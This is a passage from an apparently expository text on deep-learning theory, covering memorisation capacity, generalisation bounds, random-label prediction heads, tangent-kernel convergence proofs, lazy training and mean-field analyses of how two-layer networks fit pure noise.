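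A network with too few weights gains little from making them larger. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a two-layer network with N neurons and d-dimensional inputs can fit, with a margin, at most on the order of Nd random signs, times a logarithmic factor. The permitted weight size appears only inside the logarithm. The bound becomes useless if the margin may shrink to zero, because a network with a specially built saw-toothed activation can then classify many more than Nd points.

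A network that fits the labels only approximately can be close to the minimum in both number of neurons and total weight. Bubeck and colleagues construct a ReLU network with roughly n/d neurons and a total weight of roughly √n, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the permitted error. Their construction requires the inputs to be well spread out.

Their ReLU version of Baum's construction also needs only about 4n/d neurons, and it fits arbitrary real labels exactly. But for random data its total weight is at least of order n√n, about n times the minimum. The construction uses pairs of neurons with almost identical weights, and divides the difference between their outputs by a small number δ. Both neurons in a pair must be active, or both inactive, at each training point. Some points lie very close to the boundary where the neurons switch on, so δ must be tiny, which makes the weights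 very large. Two networks of similar width can therefore fit the same labels with very different weights. Which of them gradient flow would find depends on the training dynamics.

### Small weights and the gap between training and test error

Low complexity is also useful in the other direction, because it guarantees that training and test error stay close. Bartlett and Mendelson prove this for classifiers with outputs ±1. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small failure probability), every function in the set satisfies

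$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \mathfrak{R}_n(F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the middle term is the Rademacher complexity, averaged over training sets. For 30,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is below 0.01, so the complexity decides how useful the guarantee is.

The random signs come from a step in the proof that compares the sample with a second one of the same size, which stands in for fresh data. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample does not change their joint distribution, so a coin toss can decide whether to swap each pair. The difference between the average errors on the two samples then becomes a sum with random signs, which can be large only if some function in the set correlates well with random signs.

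For the two-layer model with a bounded activation, Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap is at most C·a²/√m, where m is the network's width, a bounds the size of the second-layer weights, and C depends on the load, the activation and the noise. At a = 1, the bound for a network of width 10,000 is a tenth of the bound for width 100. The bound is small only when a is much smaller than m^(1/4), but their approximate theory predicts that the gap stays small until a approaches order √m.

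The test error on pure noise cannot fall below τ²/2, so if the gap between training and test error is small, the training error cannot fall far below τ²/2 either. This is another way to see that small weights prevent memorisation. Bartlett suggested in 1996 that his result might explain why networks with more weights than training examples often generalised well, since those networks might have had small weights. He also saw it as support for weight decay and early stopping.

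### Random-label prediction heads

For a deep network, nobody can compute the supremum in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Training the whole network on random labels gives an estimate, but the network then learns nothing about its real task. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a related measurement that can be made during ordinary training. Each training image keeps its true class and also receives a fixed random label, one of 100,000 for ImageNet or 10,000 for CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). An extra output layer, the head, is trained to predict the random label from the network's internal features, while the rest of the network trains only on the true classes.

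On ImageNet, with a vision transformer of 12 blocks, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training, compared with 0.001% for guessing. Its accuracy began to rise at around the 20th of 90 passes, slightly before training and test accuracy on the true classes diverged. A head trained on the features of an untrained network failed to memorise the labels, so the head was not doing all the memorising alone. A head attached after the first block scored almost zero, while heads attached after later blocks scored much higher.

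On CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy rose with the width of a convolutional network until it reached 100%. Across widths, it correlated strongly with the accuracy the same networks reached when trained entirely on random labels. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered the head's accuracy.

The researchers turned the measurement into a penalty by training the features to make the head fail. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the head's accuracy to chance and left training accuracy unchanged, but test accuracy fell. Near-duplicate images in the training and test sets explain part of that fall. The researchers suspect that memorising also helps when there are few examples of each kind. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping on smaller subsets of ImageNet. Even on the full ImageNet, penalising only the last block moved some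 of the memorisation into earlier blocks.

The link to Rademacher complexity is fairly loose. The complexity of a set of functions does not change during training, but the head's accuracy rises as the features change. The accuracy also depends on the size of the head, so the 70% is not an absolute measure of capacity.

The head also does not measure memorisation in the sense of fitting a label that can't be inferred from the other examples. Feldman and Zhang score that kind of memorisation by how much a network's accuracy on a training image drops when the image is left out of training. On CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy for individual images was stable across repeated measurements, with a correlation of about 0.9, but its correlation with the Feldman–Zhang scores was only 0.08. An image can be easy for the head because its features are distinctive, even if its true class is obvious from similar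 images.

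## Why gradient descent fits random labels when the network is close to linear in its weights

The constructions by Baum and by Zhang and colleagues prove that some weights fit the labels, but they don't show that gradient descent will find such weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and moves downhill on an error surface that is not convex, so it could in principle get stuck at a local minimum where the training error is above zero. With ReLU, the surface also has kinks, which standard optimisation theory handles badly. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by tracking the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. If the network is wide enough, these outputs change during training according to an almost linear equation.

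### The residual equation

Let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as the weights stay near the start, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0),\, \theta-\theta_0\rangle,$$

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input x. Fitting n labels with it amounts to solving n linear equations, with one unknown per weight. The squared error of a linear model is convex, so it has no bad valleys.

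The residual r_i = f(x_i; θ) − y_i is the amount by which the network misses label i. If the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, gradient flow moves the weights by

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{j} r_j\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

The output on example i then changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x_i), dθ/dt⟩. The labels do not change, so the residual changes at the same rate:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Kr, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle \nabla f(x_i), \nabla f(x_j)\rangle.$$

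The matrix K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 for infinitely wide networks. Its entry K_ij measures how much a step that corrects example j also shifts the output on example i. (In Montanari and Urbani's rescaled time, K/d takes the place of K.)

For a smooth activation, the equation is exact if we recompute K as the weights change. The linear approximation treats K as constant. The residual then splits into independent components along the eigenvectors of K, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). K is a matrix of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, every component shrinks to zero and the network interpolates.

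In fact K may change somewhat during training. The equation implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2 = -2\,r^{\top}Kr \le -2\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\|r\|^2,$$

so the smallest eigenvalue only has to stay away from zero. If it never falls below λ₀/2, for some positive λ₀, the squared error at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value. Nothing here requires the labels to make sense. They enter through the initial residual, while the initial kernel depends only on the inputs and the starting weights.

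### What the argument assumes

Every pair of inputs must be non-parallel. If two examples have the same input, their rows in K are identical, so K has an eigenvalue of zero. No function can fit both examples if their labels differ. In a ReLU network without thresholds, f(2x) = 2f(x), so the network cannot fit arbitrary labels to an input and its double either. Du and colleagues proved that if no two inputs are parallel, the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, of the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network is positive.

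For inputs of length one, the kernel entry for a pair with inner product ρ is ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π). If two inputs are orthogonal, both eigenvalues of their kernel are 0.5. If they are nearly the same, with ρ = 0.99, the eigenvalues are 0.973 for moving both outputs in the same direction and 0.027 for moving them apart. It therefore takes about 36 times as long to fit opposite labels to two such similar images of dogs as to fit the same label to both. This agrees with the explanation that Zhang and colleagues offered for why the loss starts to fall sooner on noise images than on photographs.

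The network must also be wide enough that its kernel at initialisation, an average over m random neurons, is close to the infinite-width kernel. Du and colleagues show that a width of order (n²/λ₀²) log n keeps the smallest eigenvalue of this initial kernel above three quarters of λ₀.

A much greater width is necessary to keep K from changing during training. The network of Du and colleagues is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle),$$

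where each a_i stays fixed at +1 or −1 and gradient descent trains only the first layer. With ReLU, K changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some training input. A neuron whose weight vector moves by a distance R can switch only if its weighted sum for that input started within R of zero, which is rare when R is small. Du and colleagues prove that K stays close enough to its initial value if no weight vector moves further than about λ₀/n².

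Each vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖r‖. The initial residual has length of order √n and shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), so each vector moves a total distance at most of order n/(λ₀√m). This distance is below λ₀/n² once m exceeds roughly n⁶/λ₀⁴, which is the width in their theorem.

A proof by contradiction shows that K stays in place and the residual shrinks fast, even though each depends on the other. If some weight vector reached the permitted distance, there would be a first time at which this happened. Until then the residual would have been shrinking fast, so no vector could have travelled that far. Therefore, no weight vector ever reaches the permitted distance.

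Finally, the output scale must be large enough. The factor 1/√m corresponds to lazy initialisation in the two-layer model of Montanari and Urbani. If the factor were 1/m, as under mean-field initialisation, the kernel would be m times smaller and training would take m times longer. The bound on each vector's movement would then stay at n/λ₀ however many neurons were added.

### A case with three examples

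Suppose there are three training examples, K is constant with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, and the network's output starts at zero. The initial residual is then the negative of the label vector. If the label vector points along the top eigenvector, the squared error falls as e^(−20t) and reaches 1% of its initial value at t = 0.23.

Random Gaussian labels have no preferred direction, so on average a third of their squared length lies along each eigenvector. The component with eigenvalue 0.1 does not lose 99% of its squared size until t = 23, which is 100 times later. The average squared error, as a share of its initial value, falls like this:

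| Time | Labels along the top eigenvector | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.23 | 1% | 53% |
| 2.3 | practically 0 | 21% |
| 23 | practically 0 | 0.3% |

With random labels, the error falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as only the components with small eigenvalues remain.

### Why random labels take longer than true ones

The proof by Du and colleagues gives the same guarantee for every set of labels, so it cannot explain why random labels take longer. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, followed each eigenvector separately. For a wide enough two-layer ReLU network with small initial outputs, they proved that after k steps of size η the distance between outputs u and labels y is

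$$\|y-u(k)\| \approx \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,\langle v_i,y\rangle^2},$$

where λ_i and v_i are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the infinite-width kernel. This is the three-example calculation with n examples and finite steps.

They then computed the kernel for images from two classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from two classes of CIFAR. The eigenvalues fell off steeply. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while the random labels had components of similar size along all the eigenvectors, so gradient descent fitted the true labels faster. Training was slowest on the worst possible labels, which they constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

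True labels line up with the top eigenvectors because similar images usually belong to the same class. In the pair with ρ = 0.99, equal labels lie along the fast eigenvector and opposite labels along the slow one. With random labels, two similar images get different classes about as often as any other two images do.

The size of the slowdown depends on how far the error must fall. In the three-example case, training on random labels takes about 9 times as long as training on aligned ones to halve the squared error, but about 76 times as long to reduce it by 99%. A classifier only needs to rank the right class first, which can happen well before the squared error reaches zero. The theory is therefore compatible with the "small constant factor" that Zhang and colleagues reported, but it does not predict that factor, because their networks were deeper, distinguished ten classes and were trained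 with a decreasing step size.

Gradient descent also has to move the weights further to fit random labels. Arora and colleagues proved that the weights' total distance from their starting values is close to √(yᵀK⁻¹y). The expression under the root is the sum of the squared components of the labels, each divided by its eigenvalue. In the three-example case, with labels of total length one, the formula gives about 0.32 for aligned labels and 1.92 for random ones.

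They turned this distance into an upper bound on test error, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) plus a small term, for a loss between 0 and 1. This bound depends on the labels, unlike the measures of richness that the 2016 experiment had discredited. In their experiments, the bound rose with the share of random labels and roughly followed the measured test error. For purely random signs, it is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum loss of 1. The eigenvalues of this kernel average 1/2, so yᵀK⁻¹y is on average at least 2n and the bound is about 2 or more.

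### How much width the proofs needed

The condition of Du and colleagues requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. Since λ₀ cannot exceed the average eigenvalue of 1/2, this is at least 2.5 × 10²⁹ neurons for 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. The perceptron that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 had 512. The required width is even larger if some inputs are close together. According to *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019), if inputs of length one are separated by a distance φ, λ₀ is guaranteed only to be at least of order φ/n², which gives a width of order n¹⁴/φ⁴.

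In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) prove convergence for deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, provided that the inputs are at least a distance δ apart and the width exceeds a polynomial in n, 1/δ and the number of layers. They show that the error surface is almost convex in a large enough region around the random start. They admit that the polynomial is "quite large" and may not apply to practical networks, and attribute most of its size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU.

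Small experiments suggested early on that most of this width was unnecessary. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) describes training two-layer networks with 10,000 neurons on 50 random inputs with labels drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The error fell exponentially for all six initial sizes of the second-layer weights, even though the condition of Du and colleagues would require at least 250 billion neurons.

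With a smooth activation, neurons do not switch on and off abruptly, so K changes gradually. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved that gradient descent on such two-layer networks fits any labels exactly once the number of weights, md, exceeds n², up to constants, where n is the number of examples. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, n² is 2.5 billion, while the perceptron had about 1.2 million weights. Counting equations and unknowns suggests that md > n should be enough.

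Montanari and Zhong, in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, closed this gap for the linearised network, apart from logarithms. They take inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and first-layer vectors spread uniformly over the unit sphere. The number of examples n may grow like d or any higher power of d, except close to the whole powers d², d³ and so on. The activation may be almost any function in common use, including ReLU, but not a low-degree polynomial. If

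$$n \le \frac{md}{(\log md)^{C}}$$

for a suitable constant C, then with high probability K is invertible and the linearised network can fit any labels whatever.

The smallest eigenvalue even approaches a positive constant. When n is larger than d but well below d², this constant is the variance of σ′(G), the slope of the activation at a standard Gaussian number G. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, half the average eigenvalue. For random inputs in high dimensions, gradient descent therefore fits no direction much more slowly than the average one, whereas Arora and colleagues found a steep spectrum for real images. In a numerical test at d = 20, K became invertible and the training error fell sharply to zero as md passed n.

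A further theorem concerns the actual, nonlinear network under gradient flow, and needs additional conditions. The network has m pairs of neurons. The two neurons in a pair start with the same first-layer weights and have fixed second-layer weights of opposite sign, so the output starts at exactly zero:

$$f(x) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{2m} b_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle), \qquad b_i=\pm 1.$$

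The activation must have a bounded second derivative, which rules out ReLU, and the labels must not have heavy tails, which Gaussian noise satisfies. Besides the condition on md, the output scale s must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{md}}.$$

Gradient flow then drives the training error to zero exponentially fast, with a probability that approaches one exponentially in n.

At the usual output scale, where s is near 1, the extra condition again requires md to be of order n². A network with fewer weights needs a larger output scale. For example, with d = 100, m = 1,000 and n = 30,000, s must be about 95, ignoring constants and logarithms. Up to a factor of √2, s equals the scaled second-layer size γ in Montanari and Urbani's model. Lazy initialisation with γ = 1 therefore has a far smaller output scale than the theorem requires at this load, and the gap widens as the network and training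 set grow together.

*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) extends the near-optimal count to deep networks with smooth activations. The result holds when no layer is wider than the previous one by more than a constant factor and the number of weights between the last two hidden layers grows faster than n log⁸ n. Ignoring logarithms, widths of order √n are enough, which means a few hundred neurons per layer for n = 50,000 examples. But log⁸ n is nearly 190 million for that n, so the logarithms are not negligible in practice.

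Their convergence theorem for gradient descent also relies on large initial weights. It multiplies the usual variance of the last layer's initial weights by d³n², which would make those weights almost six billion times larger in the CIFAR-10 experiment. In practice, much smaller weights were again enough. They used Adam to train four-layer ReLU networks from an ordinary starting scale on Gaussian inputs and labels, and the loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √n. In 2026 Iurada and colleagues still cited this paper for the result that slightly more weights than examples suffice in deep networks.

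### Output scale rather than width alone

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) explain why a larger output scale can make up for a smaller width. They call training "lazy" when the network behaves like its linear approximation throughout, and show that almost any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number.

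Scaling up a model's output can make training nearly linear, even when the model has only one weight. Suppose f(w) = s(w² − 1) is trained to fit the label 1, starting from w = 1, where the output is zero. The solution satisfies w² = 1 + 1/s. With s = 1, the weight must grow from 1 to about 1.41, and the kernel, 4s²w², doubles. With s = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, and the kernel changes by 1%, so training is nearly linear.

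For the general case, Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of a small gradient step: the relative drop in the loss and the relative change in the gradient of the output. Training stays lazy if the loss falls substantially before that gradient has changed much. With squared loss this holds when

$$\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where f and y now stand for the whole list of outputs and labels, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by s multiplies the numerator by s and the denominator by s². If the initial output is zero, the ratio therefore falls as 1/s.

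For two-layer networks whose random neurons cancel on average at the start, they bound the ratio by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{m\,c(m)},$$

where c(m) is the factor in front of the sum over neurons. If c(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network gets wider. If c(m) = 1/m, the last term stays at 1 however wide the network is, and training can remain nonlinear. Width thus leads to lazy training only in combination with a scaling that makes the network's potential output grow.

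The calculation holds the data fixed while m grows. If n grows in proportion to m, the number of labels to fit also grows, and a factor of 1/√m no longer guarantees that training is lazy.

Increasing the scale s cannot make up for having too few weights, because K has a zero eigenvalue at any scale if the network has fewer weights than examples. But Chizat and colleagues prove that if K is positive definite and the output is zero at the start of training, the training error converges exponentially to zero when s is large enough. This holds for any model whose derivatives are smooth enough.

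### Networks that leave the near-linear regime

The main objection to this explanation is that successful networks do not usually train this way. Chizat and colleagues took VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, subtracted its initial output and multiplied the rest by factors of up to ten million. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, accuracy dropped as the factor grew and then levelled off. They also trained wider versions of VGG-11 and of ResNet, another standard design, at the ordinary scale and in the lazy regime. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

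| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The lazy networks have low training accuracy even though they have far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of K are tiny compared with the largest. Gradient descent may be converging to a solution, but the error along the eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues shrinks too slowly for any realistic training run. If this happens with true labels, random labels should take even longer to fit, because a larger share of the label vector lies along those eigenvectors. The near-linear theory therefore does not explain how quickly ordinary deep networks memorise.

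A very wide network does not have to train lazily either. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that there are other infinite-width limits, in which the network is not lazy and can perform better. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how theorists have since turned from the lazy regime to the dynamics of networks whose internal features change during training.

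The proofs were meant to settle whether gradient descent can reliably fit arbitrary labels despite a non-convex error surface. They give a sufficient condition under which it can, so it does not matter for this purpose that other networks succeed in other ways. The residual equation also holds outside the lazy regime. The error keeps falling as long as the residual does not end up entirely in directions where the kernel K is zero, and the fit speeds up if K grows during training. But the fit is no longer guaranteed, because K now depends on how the weights have moved.

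In Montanari and Urbani's two-layer model with the load held fixed, the first-layer weights move far from their initial values even under lazy initialisation. A kernel computed at initialisation therefore cannot predict the whole course of training.

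## When the training error falls, from large and from small initial weights

Suppose that the second-layer weights stay fixed while gradient flow trains the first layer on pure noise. Whether the network fits the labels then depends on the scaled second-layer size γ = a/√m. Above a certain value, the interpolation threshold γ*, the training error reaches zero. Below it, training stalls at a positive error, written e*(γ). The threshold depends on the load, the activation and the strength of the noise. When both layers are trained, γ can grow until the network can fit the labels. Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the training of very many weights by closed equations for a few averages, to calculate how long this takes. The time depends on whether the second-layer weights start large (lazy initialisation) or small (mean-field initialisation).

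### The unit of time and three rates

One unit of the rescaled time t equals n/d = αm units of ordinary training time, so at a fixed load the unit gets longer as the network gets wider. A time "of order m" grows in proportion to the width when measured in units of t at a fixed load.

The slowest process is the growth of γ, and a short calculation shows why. Gradient flow changes each second-layer weight at the rate

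$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(y_k - f(x_k)\big)\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x_k\rangle),$$

which is the load times the correlation between the neuron's activation and what the network still gets wrong. Multiplying by a_i and averaging over the neurons gives

$$\frac{d\gamma^2}{dt} = \frac{2\alpha}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(y_k - f(x_k)\big)f(x_k).$$

The product (y − f)f is at most y²/4 for any output f, so γ² grows by at most about ατ²/(2m) per unit of time. Any sizeable growth of γ therefore takes a time of order m.

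The first layer moves faster. To describe it, let h(q) be the average product of two neurons' activations on Gaussian inputs when their first-layer vectors have inner product q. The slope h′(0) measures the linear part of the activation. The DMFT equations contain two more rates, one for the linear part of the network's output and one for the turning of the first-layer vectors. Each typical time is roughly one divided by the rate:

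| Process | Rate, up to constants | Time from a lazy start | Time from a mean-field start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linear part of the output settles | αh′(0)γ²m | order 1/m | order 1 |
| First-layer vectors turn by a large angle | √α τγ | order 1 | order √m |
| γ grows | at most 1/m | order m | order m |

The two starts differ because γ is a constant under lazy initialisation but only a(0)/√m under mean-field initialisation, which slows both first-layer processes.

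### From a lazy start

Take the activation σ(z) = √0.3 z + (z² − 1)/2, for which h(z) = 0.3z + z²/2, and set τ = γ(0) = 1. If every pair of different neurons has the same inner product q, the mean square of the network's output is

$$\gamma^2\big[h(1) + (m-1)\,h(q)\big].$$

At the start, the first-layer vectors are random and nearly perpendicular, so q is close to zero and the output's mean square is h(1) = 0.8. The output is not yet correlated with the labels, so the training error is half of 1 + 0.8, or 0.90. A lazy start is therefore worse than the null model, which outputs zero and has an error of 0.5, so gradient flow first reduces the size of the network's output.

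The network can easily cancel the linear parts of its neurons by making the first-layer vectors add up to zero, which happens when every pair has an inner product of about −1/m. In a wide network (m − 1)h(−1/m) is then close to −0.3, so the mean square of the output falls to 0.5 and the training error to 0.75. The quadratic parts do not cancel, because they contribute only about 1/(2m) to (m − 1)h(−1/m).

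The vectors barely have to move for this. The average of m random unit vectors has length 1/√m, and subtracting it from each vector is enough. At width 1,000, each vector moves by about 0.03.

Montanari and Urbani solve the equations for this stage explicitly. At a load of 0.5, the solution for the example is

$$\text{training error} = 0.75 + 0.15\,e^{-0.3\,mt}.$$

For a network of width 1,000, half of the drop in training error happens by t = 0.0023 and nine tenths by t = 0.0077. The near-linear theory describes this stage well because the weights stay close to their starting values.

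Only the linear part of the network comes to approximate zero in this stage, because by Montanari and Urbani's formula the error stops at 0.75 instead of 0.5. In their summary of the stage, they write that the network itself comes to approximate the zero function. The network has also memorised practically nothing so far. A linear function of the input has d adjustable numbers, so it can account for only a share d/n = 1/(αm) of the noise variance, which is 0.2% at width 1,000 and load 0.5.

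The network starts to fit the noise when t is of order 1. Its first-layer vectors turn by large angles, while γ stays practically at its initial value. The near-linear theory fails at this stage. For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel K are proportional to d, so the squared distance the weights must move, yᵀK⁻¹y, is proportional to n/d = αm. Divided among m neurons, this is a constant per neuron at any width, which means a large turn because each first-layer vector has length one.

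What happens next depends on γ(0). Montanari's (2025) lecture slides, *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, give a fitted value of 0.605 for the critical load at γ = 1, the highest load at which gradient flow still reaches zero error. The example's load of 0.5 is below this, so the network interpolates, and training ends at a time that does not depend on the width. The slides plot the predicted error at 14 widths from 8 to 65,536. The second-layer weights are held fixed, which makes no difference to these two stages in a wide network. The error falls in two steps. The first comes earlier as the width grows, while the time of the second approaches a fixed value.

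The second step takes longer close to the critical load. Its fitted duration grows as the inverse square of the distance to that load, so it would be about 110 times as long at a load of 0.595 as at 0.5.

If γ(0) is below γ*, the second step ends on a plateau. Montanari and Urbani show this for h(z) = 0.9z + z²/2, with γ(0) = 1, a load of 0.3 and much stronger noise, τ = 2.5. The null model's error is 3.125. The training error starts at about 3.83, and removing the linear part lowers it to about 3.38. The first layer then fits as much of the noise as it can at γ = 1, and the error settles at e*(1), which is above zero, until t becomes comparable to m. γ then starts to grow noticeably, and the error falls from the plateau to zero as γ approaches γ*.

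### From a mean-field start

An example with small initial weights has a(0) = 1, τ = 0.6, a load of 0.3 and the activation σ(z) = √0.9 z + (z³ − 3z)/6, for which h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6. At width 1,000 the mean square of the initial output is about 0.001, so the training error starts very close to the null model's value of τ²/2 = 0.18.

By a time of order 1, the linear part of the output has settled, but this time it does not vanish. It starts out so small that it is comparable in size to the best linear fit to the noise, and gradient flow replaces it with that fit. This hardly affects the error. At width 1,000, a linear fit removes one part in 300 of the error, lowering it from 0.18 to 0.1794.

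Over times of order √m the first-layer vectors turn by large angles. The output is still tiny, so what the network gets wrong is almost exactly the label vector itself. Each neuron therefore moves so as to increase its own correlation with the labels,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k\,\sigma(\langle w,x_k\rangle).$$

This correlation is a random function of the unit vector w. Its maxima and minima come from accidental patterns in the noise.

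Physicists know this landscape from the theory of spin glasses. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the interactions between atomic magnets (spins) have random signs and strengths, so no arrangement of the spins gives every interaction its lowest energy. In the spherical version of the model, the d coordinates of a unit vector take the place of the spins, and the energy is a random polynomial in them. For the activation above, the nonlinear part of the landscape is a cubic polynomial

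$$\sum_{i,j,l} J_{ijl}\,w_i w_j w_l,$$

where w_i here denotes a coordinate of one neuron's vector. The coefficient J_ijl is proportional to the sum of y_k x_{ki} x_{kj} x_{kl} over the training examples. The labels are random, so the coefficients are random too.

Montanari and Urbani find that each neuron follows the same equations as gradient flow in this spin-glass model. All the neurons move in the same landscape, but they start in nearly perpendicular directions and hardly influence each other. Their only link is the shared second-layer weight a(t), which sets how fast they turn.

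Gradient flow in such a landscape descends quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The energy per dimension approaches a limit, the threshold energy, which is above the lowest energy in the landscape. If the nonlinear part of h is a single power c²z^k, the limit is

$$\mathcal{E} = -2c\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}.$$

No explicit formula is known for a mixture of powers. In the example, k = 3 and c² = 1/6, which gives an energy of −0.667.

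This number determines how fast the second-layer weights grow. The lower the energy a neuron has reached, the better its activation correlates with the labels, and the faster its second-layer weight increases. Once the energy is close to its limit, the growth is linear:

$$a(t) \approx A\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad A = \tau\sqrt{\alpha}\,|\mathcal{E}| = 0.6 \times 0.548 \times 0.667 \approx 0.22.$$

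Dividing by √m gives γ ≈ At/m. By this law, γ reaches 0.1 near t = 46 at width 100 and near t = 456 at width 1,000. These values of t correspond to about 1,400 and 137,000 units of ordinary training time, so a network ten times as wide takes about a hundred times as long to reach the same γ.

The linear law leaves out the starting value of a, which matters in narrow networks. With a(0) = 1, a network of width 100 starts at γ = 0.1, so t = 46 estimates the time γ takes to double. The law also somewhat underestimates the time needed, because growth is slower at first, before the neurons point in good directions, and slows again as the error shrinks.

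In the limit of infinite width, the training error stays exactly at τ²/2 through both of these stages. At finite width, once the neurons have settled, each one's correlation with the labels is about τ|𝓔|/√(αm), and the error is below τ²/2 by roughly aτ|𝓔|/√(αm). With a still near 1, this first-order estimate gives an error of about 0.16 at width 1,000 and 0.11 at width 100. The gap shrinks only as 1/√m, so the error stays nearly constant only in very wide networks.

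The main drop in training error comes when t is of order m, because γ is then no longer small. From then on, training in a wide network does not depend on a(0). The strength of the noise does not affect the timing either, because A and γ* are both proportional to τ.

### How the error follows γ

At times of order m, the first layer adjusts far faster than γ changes, so the process is what physicists call adiabatic. In a network of width 1,000, the first-layer vectors can adjust for hundreds of units of time before γ grows appreciably. They therefore fit the noise about as well as they could if γ were fixed at its current value, and the training error is close to e*(γ(t)).

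The equation for γ² above can be rewritten to show what drives the slow change:

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -\frac{\alpha}{m}\,\frac{\partial \hat{R}_n}{\partial \gamma},$$

where the derivative leaves the first layer as it is. So γ grows as long as a larger output would reduce the training error. When the error reaches zero the derivative is zero too, and growth stops.

This happens close to γ*. A network that starts with small weights, below γ*, ends near it and has nearly the smallest second-layer weights with which gradient flow can interpolate. One that starts above γ* stays roughly where it started, so its second-layer weights remain larger than necessary.

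The evidence for this account varies in strength. Montanari and Urbani have explicit solutions for the stage in which the linear part settles. For the stages of order 1 (lazy) and √m (mean-field), they assumed a scaling with width for each quantity, checked that the assumption is consistent with the DMFT equations, and derived simpler equations for the limit of large m. Numerical solutions of the full equations approach these limits closely. The formula for A also relies on established results about spin glasses.

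For times of order m, the evidence comes from numerical solutions of the full equations. The curves of γ against t/m for different widths nearly coincide, and Montanari shows this for widths from 8 to 16,384. The curves of training error against t/m also nearly coincide, and the curves of training error against γ approach the separately computed e*(γ).

The claims that limiting curves exist, that the error equals e*(γ), and that γ ends exactly at γ* all rest on this agreement. The finding that a wide network with fixed second-layer weights below γ* makes no further progress at times of order m is also numerical. Montanari and Urbani describe exact equality between the error and e*(γ) as an open problem. For a mean-field start, they write only that the final γ is approximately γ*.

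### Comparison with networks trained by SGD

The DMFT calculation replaces the network with a simpler random model and the training steps with continuous motion. To see how much these simplifications matter, Montanari and Urbani trained actual two-layer networks on pure noise with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They used a(0) = 1, τ = 0.6 and the same h as in the mean-field example.

The measured second-layer weights and training errors followed the predicted curves closely. The weights stayed near their initial value for longer in wider networks, and the error began to fall rapidly at about the time the weights began to grow. Plotting a/√m against t/m brought the results for different widths approximately onto one curve. This is good evidence for the order-m time scale, because the prediction had no parameters fitted to the SGD runs, but it covers only one activation and one kind of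 input.

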